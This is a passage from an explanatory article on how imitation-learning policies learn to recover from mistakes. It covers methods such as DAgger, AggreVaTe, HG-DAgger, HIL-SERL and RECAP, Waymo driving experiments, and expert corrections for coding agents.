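Random noise in the motor commands mainly produces small deviations from the expert's normal path and is unlikely to reproduce an error of judgment. For example, a robot might mistake a ketchup bottle for the mustard and clear a path to it, but a human demonstrator whose movements were disturbed by noise would still be reaching for the mustard.

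### Rewritten trajectories

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at Waymo, created deviations by editing recorded drives. In *ChauffeurNet*, they trained a network on about 60 days of human driving. The network's input was an overhead drawing of the road, the traffic lights and a box for each vehicle, and its output was the car's path over the next two seconds. Moving the car in such a drawing is much easier than moving it in a camera image.

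The researchers kept the start and end of a recorded path but moved its midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They fitted a smooth curve through the three points and discarded curves too sharp to drive. From the midpoint on, the edited path shows how to return. They gave each edited example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network wouldn't also learn to swerve.

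Some edited paths hit another car or leave the road. The researchers kept these paths and added penalties to the training objective for any overlap between the car's predicted position and another vehicle or an off-road area. These penalties go beyond imitation because an engineer, rather than the driver, specifies what counts as bad.

To test recovery, Bansal and colleagues placed the simulated car off center and at an angle as it approached a bend, using 20 combinations of position and speed. In a separate test, the car had to pass a parked vehicle. The table compares versions of the same network.

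| Training | Recovered from displacement | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 of 20 | About half the time |
| Imitation with edited paths | 10 of 20 | About half the time |
| Edited paths and penalties | 10 of 20 | About half the time |
| The same, with half the weight on imitation | 20 of 20 | About half the time |
| The same, with imitation switched off for a random half of the examples | 20 of 20 | 10 percent |

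Recovery was possible in all 20 cases, since two versions recovered in every one. The network did not learn to do this from the ordinary recordings, despite their size. With edited paths, it learned to recover in the ten slower cases, but at higher speeds it also needed a different balance between copying and penalties. The experiment therefore supports adding recovery data, but it also shows that a network may not fully learn from them.

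The version trained only to imitate never recovered, but it predicted ordinary human driving more accurately than the best version did. A developer who compared the two on held-out demonstrations would therefore have chosen the imitation-only version.

Editing a path changes the motion of only one car, while the others stay on their recorded courses. Bansal and colleagues expected that merging and other maneuvers that depend on other drivers' reactions would require exploration in a simulator, perhaps with reinforcement learning. Their network still got stuck at times when edging past an obstacle at low speed, and it could be too aggressive in rare situations. Edited paths, shifted cameras and added noise all require someone to anticipate the kind of mistake the policy will make.

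### DAgger

DAgger removes much of that guesswork by letting the learner make the mistakes. Ross and colleagues define the algorithm as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy attempt the task. Optionally, let the expert choose the action at each step with some probability β, which shrinks from round to round.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every state visited, no matter who was in control.
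4. Add these labels to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The expert can provide labels without affecting the attempt in progress. Stéphane Ross told Understanding AI that he created labels for a racing game by steering as if he were driving, turning toward the center of the road whenever the car began to leave it, while the policy controlled the car.

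An earlier algorithm, forward training, had a similar guarantee but trained a separate policy for every step, each on the states the earlier policies had reached. The learner driver's lap would have required 1,200 policies trained in sequence, whereas DAgger produces a single policy for the whole lap.

### Why the errors stop compounding

The proof uses results from *online learning*, which studies decisions made in rounds when the loss becomes known only after each decision. In round i of DAgger, training produces a policy π_i, whose own attempts then determine the states on which it has to agree with the expert. Let ℓ_i(π) be the rate at which a policy π disagrees with the expert on those states. A training method has *no regret* if its average loss over N rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

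$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0$$

Retraining on all the data collected so far has this property if the loss function is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point). The intuition, from lecture notes by Bagnell and colleagues, is that each new batch makes up a smaller share of the dataset, so the policy gradually stops changing. The states it trained on then closely match the states it will reach.

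The left side of the inequality is the average rate at which the policies disagree with the expert on the states they reach themselves. At least one of the N policies must have a disagreement rate, ε, no higher than this average.

To turn disagreements into cost, suppose that the learner drives for the first t steps of an attempt and the expert drives the rest. If the handover moves one step later, the learner chooses one more action. That action adds at most μ to the expected cost if it differs from the expert's, and nothing if it doesn't. Moving the handover from the start of the attempt to the end takes H such changes, so:

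$$J_{\text{cost}}(\pi)-J_{\text{cost}}(\pi^E)\;\le\;\mu H\varepsilon$$

With a horizon of 200 and a disagreement rate of 0.001, DAgger's limit is 2 if the expert can recover from any mistake with an added loss of at most 10 (μ = 10). The quadratic bound for behavior cloning is 40. But if one mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, μ is about 200 and DAgger's limit is also about 40. DAgger can still collect expert labels after such a mistake, but following them won't bring the learner back on course.

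Several conditions weaken the guarantee in practice. The learner has to handle more varied states than the expert visited, so its error rate ε may be higher than in behavior cloning. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to μH. Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so for them the theorem gives a reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it. DAgger also offers less benefit in the cases where Foster and colleagues showed that behavior cloning already avoids quadratic growth.

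### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, the racing game on which Bagnell's comparison is based. In that comparison, more demonstrations did not help. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the demonstrations and labels, and the policy updated the steering five times a second from a 25 by 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels.

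After five rounds of DAgger the policy almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. A policy trained with SMILe, an older method that switches at random between policies from different rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. All 20 laps took about 67 minutes of driving, so a person could teach recovery in this game in an afternoon.

In the second experiment, a policy learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of each move. The policy received 27,152 yes-or-no features of the recent images and Mario's condition, and chose which of four buttons to press. Each of the 20 rounds supplied 5,000 labels. The researchers measured how far Mario traveled in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

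The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before it reached one, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to an obstacle. DAgger's later rounds did include that situation, and the policies learned to get free. The average distance reached 2,980 when the expert was in control only in the first round and 3,030 when its share of control halved every round, perhaps because the expert sometimes freed Mario and let the policy reach more varied states.

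The third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with the previous letter as a clue. A program that read each letter independently was 82 percent accurate. Training it with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised accuracy to 83.6 percent. DAgger, which trained it on its own guesses for the previous letter, reached 85.5 percent. The gain is much smaller than in the games, as one would expect when a wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input.

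The largest improvements came in the two games, where the learner's mistakes led to situations the expert avoided, though both games are simple by current standards.

### Judging an action by the cost to the expert

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use the example of a road beside a cliff to show how this can go wrong. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert at almost every step.

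Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), replaces the question "what would the expert do here?" with "how much would it cost the expert to finish from here if the learner did this?" In each attempt, the learner acts until a randomly chosen step and then tries some action. The expert takes over and completes the task, and the algorithm records the total cost from that step on. Training then looks for the policy whose actions leave the expert with the lowest cost:

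$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i}\widehat{\text{cost}}^{E}\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big)$$

The hat marks an estimate, because no attempt tries every action in a state. If drifting onto the grass costs the expert 2 and going over the cliff costs 100, training strongly favors making the first error to avoid the second. Harmless disagreements with the expert no longer add to the measure. After enough rounds, the learner's expected extra cost is at most H times its average excess in this measure.

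This information takes a lot of work to collect. In its basic form, AggreVaTe gets one number from each attempt, while a labeled lap of Super Tux Kart yields about 1,000 steering commands. AggreVaTe also requires a way to measure the cost of the result, which DAgger doesn't. The expert can reduce the work by estimating the remaining cost instead of finishing the task.

A learner trained with AggreVaTe can do better than the expert. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) describes AggreVaTe as one approximate step of improvement on the expert's policy, and DAgger as the special case in which cost means distance from the expert's action. AggreVaTe can learn to take an action the expert wouldn't choose if it makes the rest of the task easier for the expert, whereas DAgger would count that action as an error.

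But scoring actions by how well the expert would do afterward can mislead a weaker learner, which has to continue by itself. Ross and Bagnell imagine a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert finishes sooner on the narrow road, so that road always scores better at the fork. If no policy available to the learner can stay on the narrow road, the learner will still choose it and eventually fall, even though it could have driven the safe one.

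### Letting a human take over

People have trouble supplying the labels that DAgger requires. A driver corrects the steering partly by feeling how the car responds, but in the simplest form of DAgger, the driver's steering has no effect on the car. If control switches between the person and the policy, the car seems to react late. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) compares the effect to the oscillations that can arise when a pilot overcorrects an aircraft, and argues that it lowers the quality of the labels.

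In the human-gated version, the policy drives until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person takes full control, drives back to safety and hands control back to the policy. The algorithm records labels only during these takeovers, adds them to the data and retrains the policy. The new data show the expert recovering from mistakes the policy made, while in normal control of the car.

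Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 meters. They first trained a policy by behavior cloning on 10,000 labels, then added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further behavior cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the human had less control, which fits the explanation about poor labels. The comparison can't confirm that explanation, because the takeovers in HG-DAgger also concentrated the labels in dangerous states.

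The researchers repeated the test with a real car and simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision in about a kilometer of driving. Over a similar distance, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The researchers consider the test too small to be statistically convincing.

The takeovers also show when a person considers the policy unsafe. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks together and used the disagreement between their outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They set a threshold at the average uncertainty in the last quarter of the interventions. When the simulated car started in a state above the threshold, it collided about 12 times as often per meter as when it started below, and left the road about 20 times as often. They propose using the uncertainty measure after training to decide when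 to hand control to a more cautious system.

Human takeover depends on someone noticing danger in time. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where the expert can't recognize an unsafe situation and react quickly. A driver can see a car approaching the edge of the road, but someone watching a software agent may not discover until an hour later that it deleted the wrong file.

### Limits of the expert

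Even an expert in full control does not give perfectly consistent labels. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act partly on what they remember, so they may respond differently when the same state comes up again. If the learner can't observe what the person remembers, the labels for that state look contradictory.

An expert may also have information that the learner lacks, like the planner that read Super Mario's internal state. Suppose the planner makes Mario wait because an enemy is about to appear from off screen. A policy that receives only the screen image can't tell this moment from one when Mario should run. Trained on the expert's labels for its own states, the policy learns the best average response to what it can observe, which may be good enough or may fail in both cases.

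Interactive correction also requires the system to enter bad states during training. Laskey and colleagues found that in the simulated humanoid task, the policies DAgger ran while collecting data earned over 80 percent less reward than the expert. With DART, the expert remained in control and earned only 5 percent less. Falls are harmless in simulation, but a real humanoid may break, and a real car needs a safety driver.

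How much of the expert's time is needed depends on how often the policy fails. Takeovers require few labels once the policy is good, which is why Kelly and colleagues needed fewer in their last round, but someone still has to watch. If a policy makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 attempts, a person has to watch 1,000 attempts on average to correct it once. Algorithms such as *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bring in the expert only when a state is new or risky, which saves time only if the system can recognize those states.

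Correcting a learner also takes more work when it can make more kinds of mistakes. Understanding AI argues that Ross could correct his kart because it made only two kinds of error, too far left and too far right, while a language model can go wrong in more ways than any number of people could correct. This argument applies to human labelers in particular, since a stronger model can supply the corrections instead.

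DAgger can only bring the learner closer to what the expert would do, so if the expert doesn't know how to act well in an unusual state, the learner won't either. AggreVaTe loosens this limit by scoring results, but it still computes every score on the assumption that the expert will complete the task. Swamy distinguishes methods that need an expert who can answer questions from those that only need the learner to act in the environment, and develops some of the second kind that start from an ordinary set of demonstrations. These methods infer a reward from the demonstrations, and the learner then learns to recover by trial and error.

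## Recovery learned from outcomes in robots and cars

A policy trained on the results of its own attempts can learn to recover from a mistake that no demonstration contains. It makes the mistake during training, some of those attempts still succeed, and the update raises the probability of the actions that corrected the mistake. Robots and cars that learn this way usually start from demonstrations, and sometimes a person takes over when they get stuck.

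### Ten attempts with the same slip

Suppose the learner driver makes ten attempts at a short course, and in every one the car runs onto the grass at step 3. At step 4 the policy steers back with probability 0.2 and otherwise holds the wheel straight. In two attempts it steers back, completes the course and scores 1. In the other eight the car hits a hedge and the attempt scores 0.

The baseline is the average score, 0.2. Every action in the two successful attempts gets a weight of +0.8, and every action in the eight failures gets −0.2. The slip at step 3 happened in all ten attempts, so its weights add up to 2 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = 0, and the update leaves its probability unchanged. At step 4, the positive weights go to steering back and the negative ones to holding straight, so both make the policy more likely to steer back.

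Let p be the probability of steering back, and let the network control it through a single number z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising z by a small amount increases the log-probability of steering back at a rate of 1 − p, or 0.8, and lowers that of holding straight at a rate of p, or 0.2. With step size α, the ten attempts together change z by:

$$\Delta z=\alpha\big[\,2(0.8)(0.8)+8(-0.2)(-0.2)\,\big]=1.6\,\alpha$$

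If α is 0.5, z rises by 0.8 and the probability of steering back goes from 20 to 36 percent. If later batches of ten match the expected proportions, the probability reaches 64 percent after the second batch, 85 percent after the third and 91 percent after the fourth, without anyone demonstrating the action or labeling it as correct.

The policy still slips every time. It can learn to avoid slipping only if some attempts happen without a slip, and the advantage of avoiding it shrinks as the policy gets better at recovering. With a pass-or-fail score, staying on the track scores 0.8 more on average than slipping when p, the chance of recovering, is 0.2, but only 0.09 more when p is 0.91. Scoring time as well preserves some of the advantage, because a detour over the grass takes extra steps.

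### Luck, a check and credit

The policy can learn to recover only if some attempts succeed by chance. When p is 0.2, all ten attempts fail 11 percent of the time, and the policy doesn't change. If recovery takes three correct actions in a row, each with probability 0.2, only one attempt in 125 succeeds on average, and the policy learns nothing from 92 percent of ten-attempt batches. Demonstrations help by raising the policy's initial chance of success.

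Someone or something must also be able to check the result. A sensor can detect whether a car has left the road, but a person may have to judge whether a robot has folded a shirt properly.

Finally, training has to credit the right step. In the example, only step 4 decided the result, but every step received a weight. A *value function*, which predicts the average score the current policy will get from each state, reduces this problem. The *advantage* of an action is how much better its result is than that prediction.

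In the example, the value is 0.2 at the start and stays 0.2 on the grass, because this policy always slips. It rises to 1 after steering back and falls to 0 after holding straight. Steering back therefore has an advantage of +0.8, holding straight has −0.2, and every other step has 0. These are the same weights as before but now apply only to the action that mattered. The value function has to be learned from the same outcomes, so it can assign credit wrongly until it has enough data.

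### Practice near the expert's path

Swamy argues that a learner must act for itself because we can't tell from the expert's states whether a policy recovers from mistakes. He divides imitation methods into those that compare the learner's actions with the expert's on recorded states and those that compare the learner's own attempts with the expert's. Only the second group guarantees that a small measured error ε leads to a performance gap of order εH, instead of εH², over H steps.

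His example is a walk along a cliff, which works like the three-state problem behind the quadratic bound. If the learner steps off at the first of 100 steps in one attempt out of ten, its average error on the recorded states is only 0.001, but it spends 10 percent of its own steps at the bottom. Training that compares whole attempts therefore penalizes the fall much more heavily.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* can score the learner's attempts without outcome labels. An algorithm fits a reward function that scores the expert's attempts above the learner's. The learner then practices to raise its score, and the algorithm fits a new reward function to the remaining differences. Returning to the expert's usual states after a mistake raises the score, so with ordinary demonstrations and practice, the learner can learn to recover.

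Swamy proves that the number of practice interactions that standard methods need can grow exponentially with the horizon. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, for example, there are more than a million sequences, and in the worst case the learner must search through most of them to find a good one. To avoid this, Swamy has the learner start its practice from states in the demonstrations. One of his algorithms trains a separate policy for each step, beginning with the last. The learner driver would first practice the final meter before the finish line, then the meter before that, using the policies already trained for the later meters. The number of interactions needed to train each step's policy then grows at most as the cube of the horizon.

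Practicing this way can also teach a learner to leave room for its own errors. In another of Swamy's examples, an agent moves along a grid with three rows, and only the bottom row is bad. The expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 sometimes moves down by mistake. A cloned policy for step 1 stays in the middle like the expert, so the later mistake puts the agent in the bottom row. A policy that has practiced with the faulty second step moves up first, so the same mistake leaves the agent in the middle and it earns as much as the expert.

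Starting from the expert's states gives the learner less practice in the states that its own early mistakes lead to, and Swamy shows that its total error can again grow as εH² in the worst case. His algorithm FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) therefore mixes these starts with ordinary ones. It did better than both behavior cloning and standard inverse reinforcement learning on four of five simulated control tasks. Such starts are easy in a simulator, but nobody can place a real humanoid robot halfway through a backflip, so Swamy also developed a version that practices in a learned model of the environment.

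### Waymo's simulated cars

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested how much practice and reward each add to imitation in driving. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely an existing Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss in them.

The researchers trained four kinds of policy. Behavior cloning used only the recordings. MGAIL, a relative of inverse reinforcement learning, practiced in a simulator and tried to make its driving indistinguishable from human driving, but received no reward for safety. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) practiced with a safety reward and no demonstrations. BC-SAC combined the safety reward R with behavior cloning on the recordings D:

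$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less, and λ sets the weight of imitation. In states that people visited, both imitation and the reward guide the policy. In other states, it depends mainly on the reward, which penalizes the car for coming within a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The policy receives this penalty at every step, so the credit problem is much easier than with a single score at the end. A simpler reward that penalized only collisions and departures from the road led to more failures.

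The table shows results, averaged over three runs, for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road.

| Method | Practices in the simulator | Safety reward | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | No | No | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
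| MGAIL | Yes | No | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | Yes | Yes | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | Yes | Yes | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, MGAIL, which practices without a reward, had a failure rate about a quarter lower than cloning. BC-SAC, which uses a safety reward, had a failure rate 38 percent lower than MGAIL. Over all segments, MGAIL did slightly better than BC-SAC, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The safety reward therefore helped most in dangerous situations, which are rare in the recordings.

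It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from recovery. A ten-second segment leaves little time for errors to compound, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish a car that corrects a mistake from one that never makes it. The other road users in the simulator replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the car. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of each policy. In 15 of BC-SAC's and 6 of MGAIL's, another road user hit the car after it had departed from the recording. A real driver might have braked, so the simulator may understate BC-SAC's advantage.

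### Human corrections combined with reward

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer, fitting a timing belt and assembling a shelf. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practices while a person watches and takes over when it gets stuck, as in HG-DAgger. Unlike HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL also learns from a reward, which is 1 when an image classifier detects that the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Collecting the classifier's training images takes about five minutes.

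The system learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward after taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state, multiplied by γ:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Success first raises the value of the last action, then of the action before it, and so on back to the start. A robot can thus learn that releasing a badly gripped connector is worthwhile, because it leads to a better grip and then to a successful insertion. Since γ is below 1, quick successes are worth more than slow ones.

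The system keeps demonstrations in one data store and the robot's own practice in another, and draws half of each training batch from each. The operator's corrections go into both stores, but the robot's own actions go only into the practice store. The operator has to avoid repeatedly carrying out most of the task during takeovers. Otherwise, the system would overestimate the value of the robot's states before the takeovers, because it would credit them with successes that depended on the operator.

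HIL-SERL succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on each of 12 tasks, after one to two and a half hours of training for most of them. For ten of these tasks, Luo and colleagues trained an HG-DAgger policy with the same number of attempts and a comparable number of takeovers, and its success rate averaged 54 percent. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 seconds for the imitation policies.

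The researchers then removed parts of the system on three tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Demonstrations and corrections, no reward | 29 | 41 | 46 (demonstrations only) |
| Full system | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without human help, the robot apparently never had a success to learn from. Corrections solved that problem on the dashboard task, where ten times the usual number of demonstrations had not. With corrections but no reward, most dashboard attempts also failed. The pan task didn't require corrections, which suggests that demonstrations alone brought the robot close enough to success to improve by practice.

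Luo and colleagues also tested recovery directly by forcing the robots' grippers open during the dashboard and handover tasks. The robots picked the objects up again and continued. When a robot had gripped a USB connector badly, it let go and tried another grip. The researchers attribute these recoveries to practice with reward but give no success rates for them. The operators' corrections may also have included similar regrasps.

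During training on the memory-card task, the gripper's paths gradually formed a funnel that led from many starting positions to the slot. Within the funnel, small changes to an action often made a large difference to its estimated value, so the policy had learned which movements mattered. The HG-DAgger policy's paths were more spread out. The funnel formed around the demonstrations and corrections, much as one would expect from Swamy's local practice.

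Perfect scores in one laboratory may not carry over to another. *ReF-HIL* (2026) adapts the public code of HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger to a different robot arm and compares them on five new tasks, including some with deformable objects. It uses both as baselines for its own method, so it isn't a neutral replication.

### Learning from labeled experience at larger scale

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, applied a similar combination to a much larger model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. This *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its training began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. For each new task, the researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations and then let it practice. People labeled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took control of the robot.

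Their method, RECAP, subtracts 1 for each step and a large amount for a failed attempt. A value function learns to predict the resulting total from each state, which amounts to predicting how many steps remain until success. The advantage over the next N steps is:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot needs 300 more steps to fold a shirt. The robot lets a sleeve slip, and ten steps later the prediction is 450. Those ten steps have an advantage of −10 − 450 + 300 = −160. The robot then spends 20 steps spreading the sleeve out, which lowers the prediction to 320 and gives those steps an advantage of +110. Neither advantage depends on whether the robot eventually folds the shirt.

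RECAP uses these numbers to give each recorded action a text label, rather than to weight the update. The label is positive if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise, and the model is trained by supervised learning to predict the action given the label. In use, the model always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. Failed attempts remain useful because they help teach the model which actions go with each label. RECAP labels all human corrections positive, assuming that the experts act well.

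RECAP more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The final model succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every task except folding varied laundry.

Amin and colleagues also ran experiments without human corrections to isolate the effect of practice. In one, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts over two rounds of 300 attempts. Its success rate passed 90 percent after the first round, and completions per hour rose by about 50 percent over both. In another, they laid a T-shirt flat in a position that often led the fine-tuned policy to fold it incorrectly, and they accepted only folds with the collar centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations, the model succeeded 97 percent of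 the time. Outcome labels were therefore enough to largely remove this error, although the model may have learned to avoid it instead of recovering from it.

Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts the robot made on its own and 360 in which a person took over. Output fell after the first round and reached twice its starting level after the second. The researchers' comparisons don't include training on the corrections alone, so we can't tell how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues see them mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and get past points where the robot would otherwise be stuck. They consider corrections less suited to details such as speed, partly because a takeover interrupts the robot and people don't correct it consistently.

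Two other ways of learning from the same shirt-folding data, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, did much worse than RECAP and hardly improved on the fine-tuned policy. Data on the robot's own attempts and their outcomes therefore helped little without a suitable way to learn from it. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, using a model that separates vision and reasoning from movement.

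### Outcomes or on-policy data

Learning to recover doesn't always require outcome labels. DAgger taught recovery by having an expert say what to do in the states the learner reached, and MGAIL reduced driving failures by having the learner practice against recordings. In Swamy's theory, too, the learner needs to act in the environment and get a useful signal there, which can come from an expert or an inferred reward.

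HIL-SERL provides the best evidence that learning from outcomes adds something, because the HG-DAgger policies it was compared with had as many attempts and a similar amount of human help. But reward isn't the only difference between the methods, since HG-DAgger learns only from the person's actions and HIL-SERL also learns from those the robot takes on its own. A cleaner test would train both methods on the same attempts, giving one an expert's label for the right action at every step and the other only the results.

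Learning from outcomes has a clearer advantage when the learner should act differently from the expert. Imitation gives a policy no incentive to work faster than its demonstrators, while HIL-SERL and RECAP both reward speed. The learner may also be less capable than the expert. In Ross and Bagnell's example, AggreVaTe sends such a learner down a narrow road between two cliffs. Outcome RL evaluates each road by how the learner's own attempts end, so a learner that keeps falling off will learn to take the longer, safer road.

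### Slow trials and faulty scores

Learning from real attempts takes time. The two rounds of box assembly required 1,920 attempts. If each lasted the full ten minutes allowed in the tests, they would take 320 robot-hours, and someone also has to reset the objects and label the results. Recovery from rare mistakes is even harder to learn. If a robot makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 attempts and recovers from it by luck one time in five, it will produce one successful recovery in 5,000 attempts on average. The T-shirt experiment avoided this problem by starting every attempt in the difficult position.

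Practice can also damage the robot or whatever it handles. Luo and colleagues used a low-level controller that limited the robot's movements during contact, so that random actions wouldn't break a motherboard. A car can't safely practice collisions on a public road, so Lu and colleagues relied on simulation. The replayed traffic became less realistic as a policy departed further from the recorded drive. Their imitation term and short segments limited this problem but also limited how much the car could explore.

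Even a correctly measured reward can produce unwanted behavior. Waymo's safety reward didn't include progress along the route, and the policy trained on it alone covered only 71 percent of the distance a human did. In one example, its car slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind. Adding a small reward for progress substantially increased the distance BC-SAC covered without much loss of safety, but a large one made its driving less safe.

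Automatic checks also introduce errors. Suppose a policy succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts and a classifier wrongly accepts 5 percent of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, about two successes and five failures receive the reward, so about 70 percent of the rewarded attempts are failures. Training then reinforces whatever made those failures look successful. Luo and colleagues addressed this by collecting extra examples of results the classifier got wrong, which works only if someone notices the errors.

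## Training language-model agents on corrections or on outcomes

A software agent can practice more easily than a robot. Many attempts can run at once on separate copies of a repository, a failed attempt does no damage, and a test suite scores the result. If a stronger model is available as the expert, developers can choose among supervised fine-tuning on the expert's transcripts, expert corrections in states the agent reached, on-policy distillation, and outcome RL.

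Li and colleagues write all four methods as versions of one objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

Training takes a state s from one source and an action a from another, then changes the log-probability of that action in proportion to the weight w.

| Method | Whose states | Whose actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The expert's | The expert's | 1 |
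| Corrections | Partly the student's | The expert's | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | The student's | The student's | How much more likely the teacher finds each token than the student does |
| Outcome RL | The student's | The student's | How much better the attempt scored than the average |

In on-policy distillation and outcome RL, the student learns only about actions it produced itself. If it never runs the failing test before editing the code, neither method can reward it for doing so. With fine-tuning or corrections, the expert can put that action into the training data.

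### An expert that takes over partway

In the simplest form of DAgger, the expert recommends actions but nobody carries them out, so it's unknown whether they would have led to a solution. In *on-policy expert corrections*, a method Lauffer and colleagues developed for software agents, the student starts the task, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and works to the end. The software converts the history to the expert's usual format without indicating that another model wrote the earlier turns. Since the expert finishes the task, the researchers can run the tests, discard the attempts that fail and train the student on the expert's turns in the rest.

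In one example, the student still hasn't found a bug after searching for 29 turns. The expert then finds it, writes a fix and tests the fix. The transcript shows what to do after a long unsuccessful search, which an expert working alone would rarely demonstrate.

Both students had already learned from transcripts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified before further training. Training on about 2,000 transcripts raised this to 39.0 percent when half were corrected expert attempts and half were ordinary ones, and to 34.4 percent when all were ordinary. The difference was 23 tasks, a relative gain of 13 percent from corrections. The relative gain for the 7-billion-parameter student was 14 percent. The best result, 40.0 percent, came from 961 corrected attempts and 2,000 ordinary ones, compared with 36.0 percent for 3,000 ordinary ones.

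Later takeovers helped slightly more. With equal amounts of data, training on corrections that began in the first seven turns gave a success rate of 31.0 percent, and training on those that began after turn 15 gave 32.6 percent. We would expect this from covariate shift, because later states differ more from the expert's, but the difference is only eight tasks out of 500.

### Successful attempts that teach bad habits

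An attempt can pass the tests and still be a bad training example. Open models often get into loops, usually by reading files piece by piece for many turns. On easy tasks, they sometimes find the solution anyway. These attempts contain long runs of nearly identical actions, so they have a large effect on training.

Lauffer and colleagues removed every attempt that repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. These attempts made up 8.5 percent of the training data for the smaller student and 3.6 percent for the larger one. Including them in training lowered the smaller student's success rate from 17 to 11 percent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, and the larger student's from 40.0 to 36.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

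The larger student also did much worse if it learned from its own turns as well as the expert's, with a success rate of 31.8 percent, hardly better than before training. The researchers also trained both students on their own complete attempts that had passed the tests and contained no loops. The smaller student improved little if at all, and the larger one got much worse.

Golubev and colleagues, by contrast, improved their model substantially by training it to copy its own successes. The models' starting points may explain the difference. Golubev and colleagues' model had not previously been fine-tuned on expert transcripts, while the students of Lauffer and colleagues had already learned from a stronger agent, so the students' own attempts were worse than the examples they had learned from.

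The failure of self-copying is also weaker evidence against outcome RL than it may seem. Self-copying gives every success a weight of 1 and every failure 0, as outcome RL does without a baseline, so the first small update has the same expected direction in both methods. But Lauffer and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of attempts, whereas outcome RL collects new ones as the policy changes. Self-copying also gives failures no weight, so they can't offset harmless-looking habits that happened to appear in a few successes.

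### A teacher that grades every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token. Thinking Machines Lab uses the difference in log-probability as the weight:

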